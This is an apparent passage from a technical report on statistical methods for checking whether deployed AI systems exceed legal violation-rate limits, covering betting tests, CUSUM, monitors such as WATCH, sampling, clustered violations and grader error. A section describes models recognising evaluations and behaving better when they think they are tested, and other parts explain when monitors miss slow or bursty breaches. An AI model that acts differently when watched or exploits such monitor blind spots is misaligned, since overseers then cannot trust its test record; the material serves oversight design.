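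Frequentists answer that what matters is how often a procedure falsely accuses compliant systems, which depends on everything the procedure might have done. The first overseer's method falsely accuses a system at the limit less than 1% of the time, and the second's does so more often, even if both produce the same record on one occasion. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) reports the same problem in simulations that repeatedly apply Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing proportions. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

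Bayesians and frequentists disagree less than it may seem when each hypothesis specifies a single rate. The Bayes factor is then a likelihood ratio, which is an e-process, so declaring a breach when it reaches 100 also limits false declarations as frequentists require. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) finds that Bayes factors also control false declarations for certain other priors, but not for all.

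When compliance covers a range of rates, a Bayes factor test may not limit false declarations of breach for every complying system. Suppose a Bayesian overseer believes that complying systems run at about 5 per 100,000 and breaching ones at 20, and declares a breach when the Bayes factor reaches 100. A system at 5 has at most a 1% chance of being falsely declared in breach. A system at exactly 10 also complies, but its chance would be about 57% with unlimited monitoring. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) calls this kind of error control "semi-frequentist" because it holds on average over the prior, not for every complying system.

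The Bayesian can fairly reply that an overseer who expects some systems to run at exactly 10 should have included them in the prior. But a developer who obeys the law has never agreed to the overseer's prior, and may deliberately run close to the limit because the law permits it. Some standard priors are a problem even in Bayesian terms. *Safe Testing* (2019) points out that if a prior depends on the planned sample size, an overseer who stops early has no correct prior to use. A Bayesian probability may still be the most useful figure for deciding where to investigate. When a declaration leads to a penalty, the frequentist demand seems stronger, because every complying developer needs protection, not just the average one.

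E-processes give each side much of what it wants. The value of an e-process doesn't depend on why the overseer stopped. E-processes also limit false declarations for every complying system, because the gambler bets at odds set by the limit itself, not by a typical complying rate. But two analysts who bet differently can get different amounts of evidence from the same record. Chugg and colleagues accept this as a limitation, though they note that p-values and priors also leave analysts choices. For a legal limit, the practical answer is to write the betting strategy into the rule before anyone grades a conversation.

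An overseer who sets alpha at 1% in an ordinary significance test cannot claim a 0.1% test after seeing a striking result. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, e-values do allow some thresholds to be chosen after the fact, as long as the decision follows rules designed for them. For example, a regulator could set fines in units of $10,000 and never impose more units than the gambler has dollars when the case closes. The expected fine for a complying developer would then be at most $10,000, even if the regulator chose the closing date and the size of the fine after seeing the data.

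## CUSUM and the detection of a later rise

A system that has complied with its limit for months can start to breach it after its system prompt changes or a new group of users arrives. A likelihood-ratio test that counts every conversation since deployment works well for testing whether the system's rate is above the limit, but it can be very slow to detect that the rate has risen above the limit at some unknown time.

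### How a good record delays detection

In the running example, suppose a system's rate is half the limit, 5 per 100,000, for its first 500,000 conversations. With p1 at 20 per 100,000, the cumulative log-likelihood ratio falls steadily to about −32.7.

Then the rate jumps to 30 per 100,000, triple the limit. The total now rises by about 0.000108 per conversation, but it has to climb from −32.7 to ln(100), or 4.61, before the overseer can declare a breach. That takes about 345,000 conversations, compared with 43,000 if the total had started from zero. At 10,000 graded conversations a day, the earlier good record lengthens the wait from four days to five weeks, and graders see about 104 violations in that time instead of 13.

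Statisticians who monitor surgeons have the same problem. One popular chart plots the running total of expected deaths minus actual deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016) warn in *Debate* that this chart can "build up credit" during a good spell. In one scenario, the normal death rate is 10% but patients 94 to 99 all die. O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison simulated this and found that the chart was past its alarm limit at patient 100 in 32% of runs. Steiner and Woodall ran the same scenario 10,000 times with a CUSUM, which does not carry credit forward, and the CUSUM was past its limit in 100% of runs.

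Whether the delay is a fault depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the average rate since deployment, the operator is entitled to let the earlier low rate offset the later high one. The system above had 25 fewer violations than the limit allowed in its first 500,000 conversations, so its average stays within the limit for another 125,000 conversations after the jump. If the limit applies to the rate at every moment, the system is in breach as soon as the rate jumps, regardless of its earlier record.

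### Page's reset

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for factory inspection that removes the credit. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, starts at S₀ = 0 and follows the rule

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + l_t)

where l_t is what observation t adds to the log-likelihood ratio, here 0.693 for a violation and −0.0001 for a clean conversation. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, the overseer resets it to zero. The overseer raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. However long the good record, the sum is never below zero when the rate rises.

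The sum S_t can also be read as the highest log-likelihood ratio the overseer could get by starting the count at any point in the past (Xie, Zou et al., 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). The overseer therefore doesn't need to know when the rate rose. With h at ln(100), the alarm sounds, for example, if seven violations fall within about 2,500 conversations, eight within about 9,400, or ten within about 23,300. An operator can check an alarm by looking at the dates of the most recent violations.

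The next table gives the average number of conversations before an alarm at this threshold when the sum starts at zero. The figures include overshoot, and the last column assumes 10,000 graded conversations a day.

| True rate per 100,000 | Average conversations before an alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 billion | 600 years |
| 8 | 27 million | 7 years |
| 10 | 3.9 million | 13 months |
| 13 | 600,000 | 2 months |
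| 20 | 100,000 | 10 days |
| 30 | 41,000 | 4 days |

After the rate jumps to triple the limit, the CUSUM therefore needs about 41,000 conversations to detect the rise, compared with 345,000 for the test without a reset. The single bet on a rate of 20 per 100,000 usually never detects a system at 13 per 100,000, but the CUSUM eventually does, because its sum has a new chance to reach the threshold after every return to zero.

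### Why a CUSUM always raises an alarm in the end

If the overseer runs a CUSUM forever on a system exactly at its limit, a chance cluster of violations will eventually push the sum over any threshold. The 1% bound on false declarations came from Ville's inequality, which applies to a gambler whose past losses still count. A CUSUM cancels those losses, so the bound no longer holds.

Statisticians instead describe a CUSUM's false alarms by its average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when the rate has not risen. Its counterpart is the detection delay, the expected number of observations between the rise and the alarm. For a system exactly at the limit, the sum loses an average of 0.0000307 per conversation when it is above zero, and Wald's approximation gives

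average run length ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0000307

With h = ln(100), this is about 3.1 million conversations. The table gives 3.9 million because it accounts for overshoot, which the approximation ignores.

A threshold of ln(100) therefore protects operators much less in a CUSUM than in a betting test, where it limits the lifetime chance of a false declaration to 1%. A system running at the limit has about a 60% chance of a false alarm in its first year. An overseer watching 100 such services would get about 93 false alarms a year. If the services all ran at half the limit, the overseer would get about one every six years in total. False alarms mainly burden operators who run close to the limit, even though the rule permits this.

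Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) write in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* that there is no standard run length comparable to the 5% level in ordinary tests. For a British heart-surgery center, they chose a threshold of 4.5, which gave an average run length of about 9,600 patients, or one false signal every nine years. Choosing a longer run length adds fairly little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. In the running example, increasing the run length from 13 months to ten years means raising h from 4.6 to 6.8, which increases the delay for a system at double the limit from 100,000 conversations to about 156,000.

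An alarm can reflect a real rise that isn't the fault of whoever is being monitored. A surgeon who takes on sicker patients will have more deaths, so Steiner, Cook and colleagues adjusted each patient's score for the risk before the operation. In their CUSUM, the death of a patient in the lowest risk group adds 0.67 to the sum, while the death of a high-risk patient might add 0.26. An overseer could make the same adjustment for an AI system whose users start sending riskier requests. But if the limit covers whatever requests arrive, the adjustment would discount the rise in violations that the limit is meant to prevent. It is more useful for explaining a rise than for detecting one.

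### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

To compare detection methods, statisticians fix the average run length and look for the method with the shortest delay. The delay depends on when the rate rises and on the observations before the rise. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging each method by its worst-case delay over both. He showed that as the required run length grows, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest achievable one approaches 1. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard for any required run length.

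For a CUSUM, the worst case is a rise that begins when the sum is at zero, as in the table above. Lorden's standard is pessimistic, as Xie, Zou and colleagues point out, because the sum will often be somewhat above zero when the rise begins. The proofs assume independent observations and known rates before and after the change. If the overseer tunes the CUSUM to a rate of 20 and the true rate rises to 13, another method could detect the rise faster.

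A more practical weakness is that the theory assumes the rise is permanent. Suppose an operator's rate triples for two days and then returns to normal. With 10,000 graded conversations a day, a CUSUM that starts from zero would raise an alarm during those two days only about one time in eight. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), the usual criteria may be unsuitable for such short changes if an alarm is no longer useful once the change has ended. For short bursts, an overseer may do better to set a target probability of detection within a fixed time and then calculate how many conversations to grade each day.

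### A new gambler for every conversation

The main rival to CUSUM is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which is easiest to explain with the gamblers from the betting tests. Before each conversation, a new gambler arrives with $1 and starts betting that the system's rate is 20 per 100,000. All the gamblers who arrived earlier keep betting too. Their total wealth is

R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) × L_t, starting from R₀ = 0

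where L_t is the likelihood ratio for conversation t. CUSUM follows only the richest gambler, and the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up everyone's money. After a rise, the gamblers who arrived around that time have lost little to the earlier good record, and their wealth soon dominates the total.

After t conversations the gamblers have brought in t dollars, and if the system complies, their expected total is no more than that. This bound also holds on average at any stopping time. If the overseer stops when the total reaches $3.1 million, the gamblers must have brought in at least $3.1 million on average, so the expected number of conversations is at least 3.1 million. A single violation can at most double the total, so for a system exactly at the limit the expected number is also no more than about 6.2 million.

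Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turned this argument into a general method. An e-detector is a running statistic that is never negative. If no change has occurred, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations by then. An overseer who raises the alarm when the e-detector reaches A gets an average run length of at least A, even if the observations are dependent and their distribution varies before the change. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an overseer who can't specify the higher rate can again divide each gambler's dollar among several rates.

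Shin and colleagues' main example was the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that played badly in the 2010–11 season. The method had to detect an improvement from an average margin of −1 point or worse to better than +1. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set the run length at 1,000 games or more. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

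The general guarantee is weak for a CUSUM. If an overseer knows only that the sum is an e-detector, a threshold of ln(100) guarantees a run length of only 100 conversations. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts version when nobody can calculate the run length directly, because it never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM does at the same threshold.

For a limit on yes-or-no violations, the overseer can calculate the average time to a false alarm directly. As long as the probability of a violation, given everything that happened before, never exceeds the limit, this average is at least as long as it would be for independent conversations exactly at the limit. The 3.9 million figure therefore doesn't require independence. E-detectors are more useful when graders score harm on a scale, or when the overseer adjusts the bets along the way.

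CUSUM detects a rise sooner than the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure under Lorden's worst-case measure of delay. But Shiryaev-Roberts has the shorter average delay when the rise comes long after monitoring began, according to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009).

### Limiting false alarms over a lifetime

Shin and colleagues note that an overseer can keep starting new gamblers and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, if the gamblers' starting stakes add up to no more than $1. For example, a new gambler could start each day, with 1/(k(k + 1)) dollars on day k, which is 1/2 on the first day, 1/6 on the second and 1/12 on the third. The overseer declares a breach when the gamblers' total wealth, including money not yet staked, reaches $100. A complying system then has at most a 1% chance of ever being falsely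 declared in breach.

The drawback is that later gamblers start with very little money. If the rate rises to triple the limit after 50 good days, the gambler who starts the next day has 1/2,652 of a dollar and needs about 116,000 conversations to turn it into $100. If the rise comes after ten good years, the next gambler needs about 195,000. The single bet without a reset would need far more, over 22 million after ten years at half the limit, but the CUSUM needs only 41,000, a third to a fifth of what the gamblers need. The number the gamblers need also keeps growing slowly as the good period gets longer.

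The choice depends on what follows an alarm. If an alarm only prompts the overseer to grade more conversations, occasional false alarms do little harm, and the CUSUM's speed justifies them. But an operator at the limit could fairly object if alarms led directly to penalties, because the CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The overseer could also use the CUSUM to decide when to investigate, and then check new conversations using a test with a fixed limit on false declarations.

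### WATCH and other monitors for deployed AI

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to test more broadly whether a deployed model still performs as it did before. Each time the true answer to a case becomes known, the monitor measures the model's prediction error and ranks it among earlier errors. If nothing has changed, the rank is random and nobody can expect to profit by betting on it. If the errors become unusually large, a gambler who bets on high ranks builds up large winnings, and the monitor raises an alarm.

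An ordinary monitor of this kind also reacts to harmless changes. In one experiment with medical spending data, a change in the mix of people made the model's prediction ranges contain the right answer more often, yet the monitor raised an alarm. WATCH avoids this by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. In tests on images, it did not raise an alarm when brightness changed slightly, but it did when the researchers severely altered 70% of the images.

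Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly WATCH detects harmful changes in how the right answers depend on the inputs. They compared it with methods that track how often the true answer falls outside the model's predicted range. The table shows the average detection delay, measured in observations, over 200 runs. "Lifetime" means at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and "run length" means an average of at least 20,000 observations between false alarms.

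| Data | WATCH, lifetime | Error tracking, lifetime | WATCH, run length | Error tracking, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime guarantee, WATCH was more than three times as fast. With a run-length guarantee, most of that advantage disappeared, and the two methods were equally fast on the bike data. The ordinary monitor without weighting was about as fast as WATCH, so the speed comes from betting on ranks, and the weighting mainly prevents unnecessary alarms. In the table, the error-tracking methods took about four times as long with a lifetime guarantee as with a run-length guarantee.

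The experiments used small neural networks for prediction and image recognition, and the monitor had to be given the correct answer for every case. The first four versions of the paper also left out an assumption that one of its theorems requires. The fifth version adds it, and Prinster and colleagues state that the experiments satisfy it.

The larger problem for compliance is that WATCH tests for change rather than whether a rate exceeds a limit. If a monitor like this tracked violations, a rise from 2 to 6 per 100,000 could trigger an alarm even though the system still complied with a limit of 10. A system that had run at 30 from the start would trigger no alarm. A CUSUM built on p0 avoids both errors because it compares the rate with the limit instead of with the system's past.

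*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends e-detectors to text and images, where the overseer may not know in advance what kind of change to look for. The gambler uses past observations to keep revising its guess about what has changed. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and the gambler bets on the answers. The method needs a sample from before the change for comparison. Thirty examples were enough in the paper's experiments, although the guarantee becomes exact only as that sample grows without limit.

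A test of adaptive monitors used notes that an AI "scribe" drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, with records from 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure of change. The questions also showed that doctors had to restructure notes or cut unnecessary text less often after the update. The monitor had correctly detected an improvement, so an overseer can't treat an alarm about change as evidence of a breach.

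### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have used Page's test for decades on a problem much like checking compliance with a rate limit, made harder because a thief can choose how to spread the losses over time. At a plant that processes plutonium, accountants take the inventory at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains at the end. The result is the "material unaccounted for" (MUF). It is rarely exactly zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors need to know when it is too large for error to explain.

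A traditional balance required the operator to clean out the process first. Near-real-time accountancy closes the balance frequently without a clean-out, and Nakahara, of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, explains that inspectors need it to meet their goals for the quantity they can detect and how quickly they detect it. But successive balances are not independent, because the final inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next. Statisticians therefore remove from each balance the part that earlier balances predict and divide the rest by its standard deviation, which gives a value called SITMUF. Page's test subtracts a fixed allowance from each SITMUF value, keeps a running sum of the results, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative.

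Page's test is popular because it performs fairly well against a wide range of losses, according to Sandia National Laboratories' software guide *Page's trend test*. Sandia attributes this finding to a series of papers that began in the late 1980s. Performing well across a wide range matters because inspectors don't know the pattern of a theft beforehand, and a test designed for one pattern can perform badly on another.

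A slow, steady diversion is the hardest pattern to detect. Suppose a plant closes a balance every week, and each balance has an independent error with a standard deviation of one unit. Inspectors tune Page's test to a loss of one unit a week, with an allowance of half a unit, and set the threshold for one false alarm a century. If a thief takes five units a week for two weeks, the test raises an alarm by the end of the second week about 95% of the time. If the thief instead takes 0.4 units a week, which is below the allowance, the test takes more than two years on average to raise an alarm, and by then the thief has taken over 40 units.

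A single test of the year's total has the opposite strengths. With a 1% chance of a false alarm, it detects the slow thief 71% of the time at the end of the first year but the fast one only 17%. The abstract of *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. Researchers have therefore compared procedures on particular loss patterns. In *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, Markin and Shipley (1982) used simulated balances to choose the best sequential tests separately for uniform and abrupt losses. In *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, Burr and Hamada (2013) compared a yearly test of the total with more frequent tests that included a joint CUSUM. One proposal from the 1980s was to run two versions of Page's test at once, one tuned to abrupt losses and the other to slow ones.

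Better statistics can't make up for poor measurements. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of MIT concluded that the International Atomic Energy Agency could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, but a 1% measurement error at a plant that handles several tons a year amounts to tens of kilograms.

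An AI operator that runs slightly over its limit, like the slow thief, takes a long time to detect. In the running example, a CUSUM tuned to 20 per 100,000 takes two months to detect a system at 13. Tuning it to 13 while keeping false alarms equally rare shortens this only to about 480,000 conversations, or seven weeks, and raises the number of conversations needed to detect a tripled rate from 41,000 to nearly 60,000. An overseer who wants to detect both small and large increases quickly can run two CUSUMs, but each will need a higher threshold to keep the combined number of false alarms the same.

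## Sampling, clustered events and grading errors

Every test described so far assumes that the graded conversations represent the traffic the limit covers. Overseers often have other material, such as test results, replayed conversations and user complaints. Most of it can show that a forbidden behavior occurs, but not how often.

### Which conversations can count

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
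|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real traffic | The rate in that traffic | The overseer needs access to the logs |
| Replayed traffic | Roughly what rate a new model would have on old requests | The replay differs from the live service |
| Fixed test suite | How often the model fails those tests | The mix of requests is artificial, and models can recognize tests |
| Targeted probing | That a weakness exists | Finding nothing means little if the search was poor |
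| User complaints | That particular violations happened | Users may not report most violations |

A sample is random if every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances can differ, because the overseer can give more weight to conversations that were less likely to be selected. But the overseer has to sample the same unit that the limit counts. Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random, so a conversation with 50 messages was 50 times as likely to enter their sample as one with a single message. That method suits a limit per reply. For a limit per conversation, the overseer should draw whole conversations or correct for conversation length.

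Replaying old conversations with a new model gives estimates before release, but they are too rough for the overseer in the running example, who has to distinguish 10 violations per 100,000 from 20. Williams and colleagues calculate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 even with a perfect copy of the live service. A replay could still reveal a rate of 100 per 100,000. Outsiders without access to logs can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic.

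Test suites are worse than replayed traffic at predicting rates, even when they consist of real prompts. One of OpenAI's suites collects prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe answers to its prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real traffic only fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. For violent wrongdoing, the suite showed a small increase while the real rate fell by a third. Among behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the suite predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, and replayed traffic predicted it 92% of the time.

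### When a model can recognize a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can tell tests from real use. They collected GPT-5.2's transcripts from real conversations, from replays and from standard tests of coding, mathematics and misconduct. They then had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from a test. The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each category of standard test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Their reasoning mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

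A detector that has to answer this question may notice more than a model working on a task, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for explicit remarks that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests for misconduct, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of production conversations. This measure may be too low, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. On both measures, the figure for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the figure for real ones.

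If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a clean test record shows little about its behavior in use. Suppose a model commits violations in 20 of every 100,000 conversations it takes to be real and in 2 of every 100,000 it takes to be tests, and it recognizes 99% of tests. Its violation rate on tests would be about 2.2 per 100,000, and it would almost always pass the SPRT. Running more tests would make this wrong result look more certain. A test failure is still worth investigating, though a model might misbehave in a test because it takes the artificial scenario for a game.

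Mixing test conversations with real ones can hide a breach. With 20 violations in 100,000 real conversations, the record is about 48 times as probable at double the limit as at the limit. If the overseer adds 50,000 test conversations with no violations, the ratio falls to 0.32, and the combined record favors compliance by about three to one. The evidence record should therefore state where each observation came from, and a test of the rate in use should exclude test-suite conversations.

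### Audits that search for failures

Many auditors don't sample at random. They grade perhaps 10 to 50 cases, choose each one in light of the earlier results, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what such an audit can prove. It can't measure the average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for hard cases. They propose testing two opposed null hypotheses instead:

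- The model's null: every group of requests above a certain size, 5% of the total in their experiments, meets a minimum standard.
- The auditor's null: within a set number of cases, the auditor's search will settle on groups that fall below the standard.

Rejecting the model's null means that a failing group exists, but if the auditor's null is rejected, the system has only passed this particular audit. Because a weak auditor will pass almost any system, a pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor's method would be certain to eventually find a failing group if one existed.

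Both tests use betting. In each round the auditor names a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will fail. The auditor rejects the model's null at the 5% level once the auditor's wealth has grown twentyfold. Bets on success test the auditor's null, but they can start only after the set number of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that before that point, no valid test can reject the auditor's null with a probability above its permitted error rate, because the search might still succeed with its last few cases.

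One experiment simulated a system that answered science questions and was weak in chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness could reject the null hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases, while auditors with a fixed sampling plan often missed the weakness and passed the system. In another experiment, a language model extracted facts about patients' lives, such as their housing and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the minimum standard of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An auditor that learned from each result gradually concentrated on the weak categories, without being told what the categories were.

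Such small samples are enough because the failures were frequent. If a category has 58% accuracy and the standard is 83%, a well-chosen bet reaches the 5% threshold after about 17 cases on average. With a limit of 10 violations per 100,000 cases, most groups of 17 would contain no violations.

A targeted search can still help enforce a limit on the average rate if the auditor knows how common the targeted group is. If a group makes up 5% of traffic, the overall rate is at least 5% of the group's rate, so a group rate above 200 per 100,000 puts the whole service over a limit of 10 per 100,000. Suppose 1% of conversations in such a group contain violations and the rest of the traffic has none. The auditor then needs about 570 random cases from the group to show a breach at the 1% significance level, compared with about 11,400 from the whole service. The cases have to come from real traffic,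 because nobody knows what share of traffic an invented prompt represents.

### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints cover all of a service's traffic, including conversations no grader sees, but their number depends on how likely people are to complain. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by comparing groups. They use a betting test, updated with each new report, to check whether a group's share of the reports is more than a chosen multiple of its share of the population.

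The interpretation of the result rests on three assumptions: the make-up of the population is known, reports arrive independently from a stable distribution, and no group reports far more readily than average. Suppose no group submits more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per actual harm. If a group then makes up at least 1.75 times its expected share of the reports, its risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

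Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. With a multiple of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 by March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 by May 8, after 241 reports. These dates somewhat overstate the method's speed, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis.

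An overseer could use the same test to compare versions of an AI model. If a new version handles 20% of conversations but accounts for half the complaints, and its users don't report violations much more readily than other users, its violation rate is probably well above average. That assumption about reporting could suddenly fail if a newspaper article about the new version made its users more likely to report violations.

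The comparison doesn't give an absolute rate, which a legal limit requires. But if the operator keeps logs, the overseer can check each complaint and count the confirmed violations, which gives a minimum for the true total. At the limit, a million conversations would contain 100 violations on average, so 150 confirmed complaints from separate users would be strong evidence of a breach, however many other violations went unreported. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence of compliance, especially for behaviors that users don't notice or don't mind.

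### One user, five violations

A user who finds a way around the safeguards could cause violations in five separate conversations within an hour. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why failures of ordinary software also come in bursts. Inputs that trigger a fault tend to lie close together, so a system that receives one will often receive several in a row. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, making another more likely. An AI agent with a memory could similarly carry an error from task to task.

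Salako and Zhao use a model with two parameters: the overall probability of failure, and the probability of failure immediately after another failure. If the first is 10 per 100,000 and the second is 80%, bursts contain five violations on average. The overall rate is then at the limit, but the conditional rate during a burst is 8,000 times the limit. Bursts can therefore make a betting test flag a system that complies on average.

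The fixed plan in the running example also fails when violations are clustered. Its cut-off of 30 violations keeps the chance of a false declaration below 1% only if violations are independent. If they always come in fives, six bursts reach the cut-off, and the chance of a false declaration is about 17%. Five violations in one burst may do five times the harm of one, but they are much weaker evidence about the long-run rate than violations by five unrelated users.

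Bursts also make a clean record weaker evidence of compliance. With bursts of five, a system at the limit has a 55% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a violation, compared with 5% without bursts. Salako and Zhao find cases in which a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, which a clean record doesn't provide.

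The size of the problem depends on how much of the traffic graders label. If they label a random 1% of conversations, they will rarely draw two from the same burst. If they label a random fraction f and violations come in bursts of five, the variance of the violation count is 1 + 4f times what it would be for independent violations. The variance is 4% larger when they label 1% of conversations, and five times as large when they label all of them. Clustering matters most for small services where every conversation is graded, and for samples made up of whole user histories.

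### Ways to count a burst

Statisticians often handle related observations with clustered standard errors, which measure how much the results vary between groups such as users. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites work showing that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when evaluators put the same question to a model repeatedly. Offsetting a threefold increase in standard error takes nine times as much data.

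Clustered standard errors don't correct for the extra false positives that repeated checks produce. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which each respondent made several choices and there were no real effects. A clustered test at the 5% level, run after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, gave at least one false positive in about 35% of the simulations. A version designed for continuous checking did so in less than 5%.

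The simplest remedy is for the overseer to count each user with a violation only once. The rule then has to set a limit per user, or per session if users are anonymous. This works if a breach means more users cause violations. But if the same users start causing ten violations each instead of five, the count doesn't change.

A better remedy keeps the limit per conversation but places one bet per user. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) takes this general approach, updating the evidence only when a cluster is complete and allowing its members to be related in any way. For a rate limit, suppose a user has n conversations, v of them with violations. The overseer multiplies the gambler's wealth by

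1 + λ(v − p0 × n)

and keeps λ small enough that the result can't be negative. If the average rate complies and users are independent of one another, this factor averages at most 1, however the violations cluster within each user. The table shows how much violations by one user multiply the wealth under each method, ignoring the tiny losses from clean conversations.

| Method | One violation | Five violations | Ten violations |
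|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bet on each conversation | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Each user counted once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One bet per user, λ = 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |

The value 0.2 suits a system whose violations come in groups of five. When such a system's violation rate is double the limit, the test takes nearly 600,000 conversations on average, compared with 119,000 if violations were independent. A better formula can't remove the need for these extra conversations, because 20 violations in four groups of five contain less information than 20 separate ones.

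The cluster also has to be large enough to hold all the related violations. If a user pauses overnight and then repeats the trick, counting by session treats the second burst as new evidence. Counting by user fails if someone opens several accounts, or if hundreds of people learn the trick from a forum post. An overseer could treat each day as one cluster, but would then have few clusters. A small random sample from a large service avoids most of these difficulties if violations are spread over many bursts.

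### When the grader is wrong

A grader can miss violations and can flag harmless conversations. Let s be its sensitivity, the fraction of true violations it flags, and let f now stand for its false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless conversations it flags. If p is the true violation rate, then

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for models that grade other models' answers. When a behavior is rare, even a small false-positive rate matters because almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 conversations, and a grader catches every violation but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations. A system that never misbehaves would then appear to be at the limit, and a system at the limit would appear to be at double the limit.

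Missed violations have the opposite effect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that graded customer-service agents and recognized only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If a grader had a sensitivity of 20% and no false flags, a system with a true rate of 40 per 100,000 would appear to be at 8 and pass. The paper points out that if such a grader flags nothing, the result puts no upper bound on the true rate.

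If the overseer knows both error rates, they can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for AI graders. But f is hard to measure precisely enough. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 1 per 100,000, people would have to check about 300,000 harmless conversations without finding a false flag. With too few labels, the correction can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to systems that sometimes recommend items missing from a catalog. For the film catalog, the grader's specificity (1 − f) was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

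Using a grader's error rates from another model is also risky. Fiedler measured graders by sensitivity minus false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Correcting both models' results with the grader's error rates on one of them can make the worse model appear better with high confidence. An overseer should therefore measure the grader's errors on the system under test.

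For rare behaviors, having people review every flagged conversation takes much less work than other ways of dealing with false flags. If a grader flags 20 conversations in 100,000 and reviewers confirm 12, the overseer counts 12. Missed violations can only make this count too low, so they can't cause a false declaration of breach. To prove compliance, however, an operator would also need reviewers to look for missed violations among tens of thousands of unflagged conversations.

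### Correcting the rate with human labels

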